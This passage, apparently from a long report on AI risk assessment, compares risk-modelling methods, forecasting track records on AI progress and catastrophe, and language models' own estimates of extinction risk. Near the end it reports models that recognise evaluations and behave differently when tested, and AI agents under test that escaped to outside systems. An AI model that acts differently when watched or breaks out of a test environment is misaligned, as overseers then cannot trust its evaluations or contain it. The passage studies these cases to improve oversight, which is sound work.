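|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Chosen attack scenarios | Causes that decide whether losses pass a limit | A taxonomy of AI systems and their effects |
| Result | A range of yearly losses in dollars | The probability of crossing a threshold | A band for each category of risk |
| Most useful for | Finding which factor adds most to the risk | Deciding when to order an audit or a pause | Finding hazards that nobody has listed |
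| Main weakness | Risks outside the scenarios, and fixed defences | No feedback loops, and many probabilities to estimate | Bands too coarse to show small changes in risk |

Working through a taxonomy should reduce omissions, but one that looks complete could mislead people, as the pruned fault trees did. The workshop paper calls the framework robust and defensible but cites no trial in which two teams applied it to the same system and compared their answers. The framework's bands also bring back some of the risk matrix's problems.

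The taxonomy could supply scenarios, attack models could supply estimates, and a network could combine these with defences. Many workshop participants thought the field should expect to use several models, as climate science does. Jackson and colleagues argue that two models can be useful even if their totals differ widely, provided they rank safeguards by value in the same order. Agreement between the models would be weaker evidence if both took their numbers from the same experts or benchmarks.

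They also caution that a set of scenarios probably gives a lower bound on the total risk. If a government would tolerate $50 million of extra losses a year and three modelled scenarios add up to $40 million, the scenarios left out could easily push the total over the limit. Such models are better suited to showing that a risk is too high than to showing that it is low enough, which is what a company has to justify under Measure 4.1. More detailed models won't necessarily help. Some participants doubted that sparse data could support elaborate models, whose results may change a lot depending on assumptions that nobody can check.

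Which method is "state of the art" under the Code therefore remains an open question. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a policy memo by The Future Society with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the state of the art as a process that a wider community of experts should advance. The memo also raises the question of how to settle competing claims. The workshop paper is the fullest comparison of the three proposals so far, and its authors include the people who developed the proposals. No independent team has yet applied all three to the same AI system.

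## How AI forecasts and written safety arguments have fared

No AI catastrophe has yet confirmed or refuted an estimate of its probability. But forecasters have also predicted what AI systems would be able to do, and many of those predictions can now be checked. These predictions matter for risk because an assessor who expects AI systems to stay weak will also expect them to do little harm.

### The 2022 tournament

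In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores for the 38 questions whose answers are now known.

On AI, both groups expected too little. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

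| What AI systems achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
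| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A single surprise of this size is weak evidence against a forecaster. One typical result favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 3 to 1. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, and would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent. They aren't independent, because a general advance in language models raises all the scores together, so the true weight of the evidence lies somewhere between the two ratios.

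By contrast, the superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

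Superforecasters expected slower change than the experts did on both AI and climate, which made them less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate. The two groups were almost equally accurate overall, so an assessor could not have told from their total scores which group to trust on AI.

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants for accuracy. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, and that such algorithms do well on both. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have slightly beaten the no-change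 algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm. Wright's law and Moore's law similarly outperformed experts at forecasting energy costs.

### Forecasts over shorter periods

Forecasts made a year ahead have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median survey forecasts with the best benchmark scores AI systems reached in 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40 percent and the best score was 40.7 percent. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 percent. Epoch AI first reported a best score of 66.3 percent and called the forecast fairly close, then corrected the score to 72.6 percent, which doubled the gap.

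The clear miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Cybench is one of the two benchmarks that SaferAI's models use to measure an AI system's hacking ability, so the forecasters were least accurate on the benchmark closest to a catastrophic risk. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* likewise describes the 2025 forecasters as about right on benchmarks, but they underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

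The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters, has fared worse on some questions. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33 percent by the time the Institute published the forecasts.

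The size of that error is uncertain because the score is based on only 15 problems, each worth almost 7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best systems before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A system that solves 14 percent of such problems in the long run would still solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but one lucky run could account for some of the gap.

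In spring 2026 the panel forecast the 80 percent time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes four times out of five. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. In 18 days the measure had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase the experts expected over eight months.

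The panel also estimated when the horizon would reach eight hours. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, but the experts' median date for eight hours was 2030, which means doubling only about every three years after 2026. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them. Medians from two questions don't have to be consistent. Because the forecasts were numerical, an outsider can see the difference and ask the experts to explain it, which would not have been possible if they had only called progress "rapid" and eight-hour tasks "some way off".

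Forecasters have also raised their estimates of AI's impact. In both summer 2025 and spring 2026, 264 of the Institute's panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters had been the more sceptical group in the 2022 tournament, but by spring 2026 their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2028, earlier than the experts'.

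The Institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert on the panel gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's median date of 2050 is easy to misread because it assumes that this agreement happens. Combining the two answers gives a 40 percent chance by 2050 and a 50 percent chance by about 2057.

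### A 250-fold disagreement

Forecasters disagree far more about catastrophe than about benchmarks. In the study that Lohn used to illustrate Belief and Plausibility, the concerned group put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, while the sceptics put it at 0.1%. A companion study suggests that the two groups reasoned differently.

The concerned participants gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to happen slowly. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics doubted. The dispute about colliders was similar, since a calculation of a tiny risk depended on about 30 steps. Because a long argument supported safety in that case and supports danger in this one, doubt about long arguments doesn't inherently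 favour either side.

Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to settle the disagreement. If a total risk of 0.25 were spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, it would be about 0.37 percent a year, and ten years without a catastrophe would favour the sceptics by only 1.04 to 1. If the concerned group expects most of the danger later in the century, those ten years would be even weaker evidence against its forecast.

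The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who forecast ordinary events well also agree about catastrophe. It split the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the short-run questions. The correlations between accuracy and views on the long-term risks were all close to zero, so giving more weight to experts with a better record, as Cooke's method does, would barely change the answer here. The test covers only 38 questions. The next batch of answers, in 2030, will allow a test over a longer period.

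### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of this kind are too unreliable for policy. Forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to count, the way insurers count house fires. They also have no tested theory that predicts what advanced AI systems will do, like the theory physicists could use to calculate the collider risk. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and the tournament results support the complaint that nobody can yet tell whose judgment to trust.

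A reply is that a decision often needs much less than an accurate probability. Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, and a government would pay $100 trillion to avoid the catastrophe for certain. By the sceptics' figure the safeguard is worth

0.1 × 0.001 × $100 trillion = $10 billion

and by the concerned group's figure it is worth $2.5 trillion. Both groups should support it if it costs $1 billion, and both should reject it if it costs $5 trillion. They disagree only about safeguards that cost something in between. This helps with cheap measures, such as reporting rules. It helps much less with expensive ones, such as a long pause in development, whose cost could easily fall inside the disputed range.

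Besides, a government that refuses to use a probability still has to decide whether to act. If it does nothing, it behaves as though the risk were below some level, which nobody can examine because it isn't written down. Critics can answer that a number invites more trust than it deserves, and that with stakes this large, even a made-up probability of 0.001 can justify almost any expense. In the example, the whole $10 billion comes from a figure that no one can check.

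Lohn thinks policymakers should keep asking for the probability but also ask his two questions about the evidence for and against a catastrophe. He accepts that the answers are also attempts to quantify something unknowable, and that policymakers should be as sceptical of them as of the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest when someone feeds a single probability into a calculation, as in the example, and weaker when someone uses several probabilities to find out where people disagree, because that doesn't require any of the probabilities to be right.

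### Asking the language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. An earlier survey had asked AI researchers this question in the same words.

| | 1,321 AI researchers | 241 language models |
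|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 5% | 10.0% |
| Average answer | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90 percent of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The models agree with each other far more than the researchers do. This agreement is less reassuring if their answers aren't independent, and Kauk thinks they probably aren't. The models have probably learned from the same published polls, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging all 241 still leaves about 71 percent of a typical model's error. The simulated experts in SaferAI's study also varied too little compared with people.

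More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0 percent at the lowest prices to 13.2 percent at the highest. Kauk considers whether more capable models have more information about their own abilities, but the pattern doesn't establish this. Allowing the models to reason for longer barely changed their best estimates but increased their stated uncertainty. The upper end of their range was 2.7 percentage points higher at the longest setting than at medium reasoning. Loss of control over AI was listed as the most likely cause in 88 percent of answers.

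A single answer from a chatbot also depends partly on chance. Kauk asked every question five times, and differences between the models and their settings explained only about half of the variation in single answers. The rest came from the same model answering differently from one run to the next.

AI systems forecast well on questions that resolve quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that the best systems roughly match superforecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points a question, a margin too small to distinguish from chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

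Neither result makes the 10 percent figure more credible. Among people, accuracy on short-run questions was unrelated to views on catastrophe, and nobody has shown that the two are related among machines. Wilson's results are also evidence against polling as many models as possible. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the weaker bots lowered the average. Kauk's median gives equal weight to cheap and expensive models, and there is no record of outcomes to help choose between them.

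### Verdicts in words

Developers must decide whether to release a model long before anyone can score a forecast about it, and many of the reasons they give publicly are qualitative. In 2025, for example, several companies added stronger safeguards to new models because tests before release "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The International AI Safety Report (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes these decisions.

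This verdict is cautious, but it doesn't include how likely the help is. Suppose a developer asks 100 novices to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that uses similar skills, half with the AI system and half with only the internet. Three succeed with the system and two without it. The success rate is 1.5 times as high with AI, but the data are consistent with a true ratio anywhere from a quarter to nearly nine. From this same result, one developer could truthfully write that it found no significant uplift, and another that it could not rule out a large one. A reader who saw only those two statements would think that the models differed.

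Like trials of novice hackers, even a large trial would test only one step toward an attack. It could not show whether people who wanted a weapon could obtain the materials, or whether the authorities would notice. A null result would therefore not prove that the risk is low, since some of the danger may not depend on that step, and a positive result would not prove that the risk is high, since an attacker would still have to obtain the materials and avoid detection.

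Words such as "low" make the problem worse. The sceptics' 0.1 percent and the AI researchers' median of 5 percent could both be called low, though they differ by a factor of 50. If a developer published a probability range with each word, as US intelligence guidelines do, others could at least score its verdicts on the more frequent kinds of harm.

Written arguments also go out of date. Many arguments for releasing a model depend on what it can't yet do, and the forecasting record suggests that people expect such limits to last longer than they do. Someone who argued on 20 April 2026 that no AI system could reliably complete three-hour software tasks had good evidence on METR's measure, but the claim was out of date by 8 May. Developers could guard against this by stating in the argument which test result would overturn it and repeating the test on a fixed schedule.

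The tests can mislead too. According to the International AI Safety Report, some models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use and behave differently when tested. Suppose an assessor gives a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would fail the test nine times in ten while a safe one would always pass. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 1 percent. If a dangerous model recognises the test half the time and then behaves well, the chance falls only to about 6 percent. The written conclusion in both cases is that the model passed.

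### Harm that begins in a test

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test reached real outside systems. The highlights released with the International AI Safety Report that February had described two elements of this risk, criminals who use AI systems to write harmful code and find flaws in software, and models that behave differently when they recognise a test. They did not describe the test itself as a place where an attack could start, and they gave no likelihood for any of these dangers.

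A short list of highlights leaves out most of a long report, so the omission is weak evidence that the experts had not thought of it. The highlights do resemble the Reactor Safety Study's warning before Three Mile Island, which was right but very general. Assessors may also fail to list testing among the hazards because they think of it as their source of evidence about danger, much as the Nimrod's owners treated its years of flying as proof of safety.

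The incidents count against any argument that relied on test agents staying inside their test environments, though they don't refute a judgment that the risk of catastrophe is low, because no catastrophe followed. If one assessor had put the chance of an escape during a year of testing at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10, one escape would favour the second by 100 to 1. A developer that wrote only "unlikely" could claim to have meant either probability.

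European regulators have begun to look for evidence beyond the tests. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a 17 July 2026 meeting between the AI Office and the companies that signed the Code of Practice. The Office discussed how information on the real-world use and behaviour of models could support monitoring and risk assessment, and complement evaluations done before release. This information would help with harms that appear after the public has a model, but an agent that escapes during an evaluation may do damage before then, and monitoring that starts at release would miss it.

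Developers would also have to report what happens in their own testing. With enough reports, analysts could learn from near misses, as NRC analysts did for reactors in 1982. An escape that reached an outside system but went no further would provide data on the later steps, including how often somebody noticed in time.
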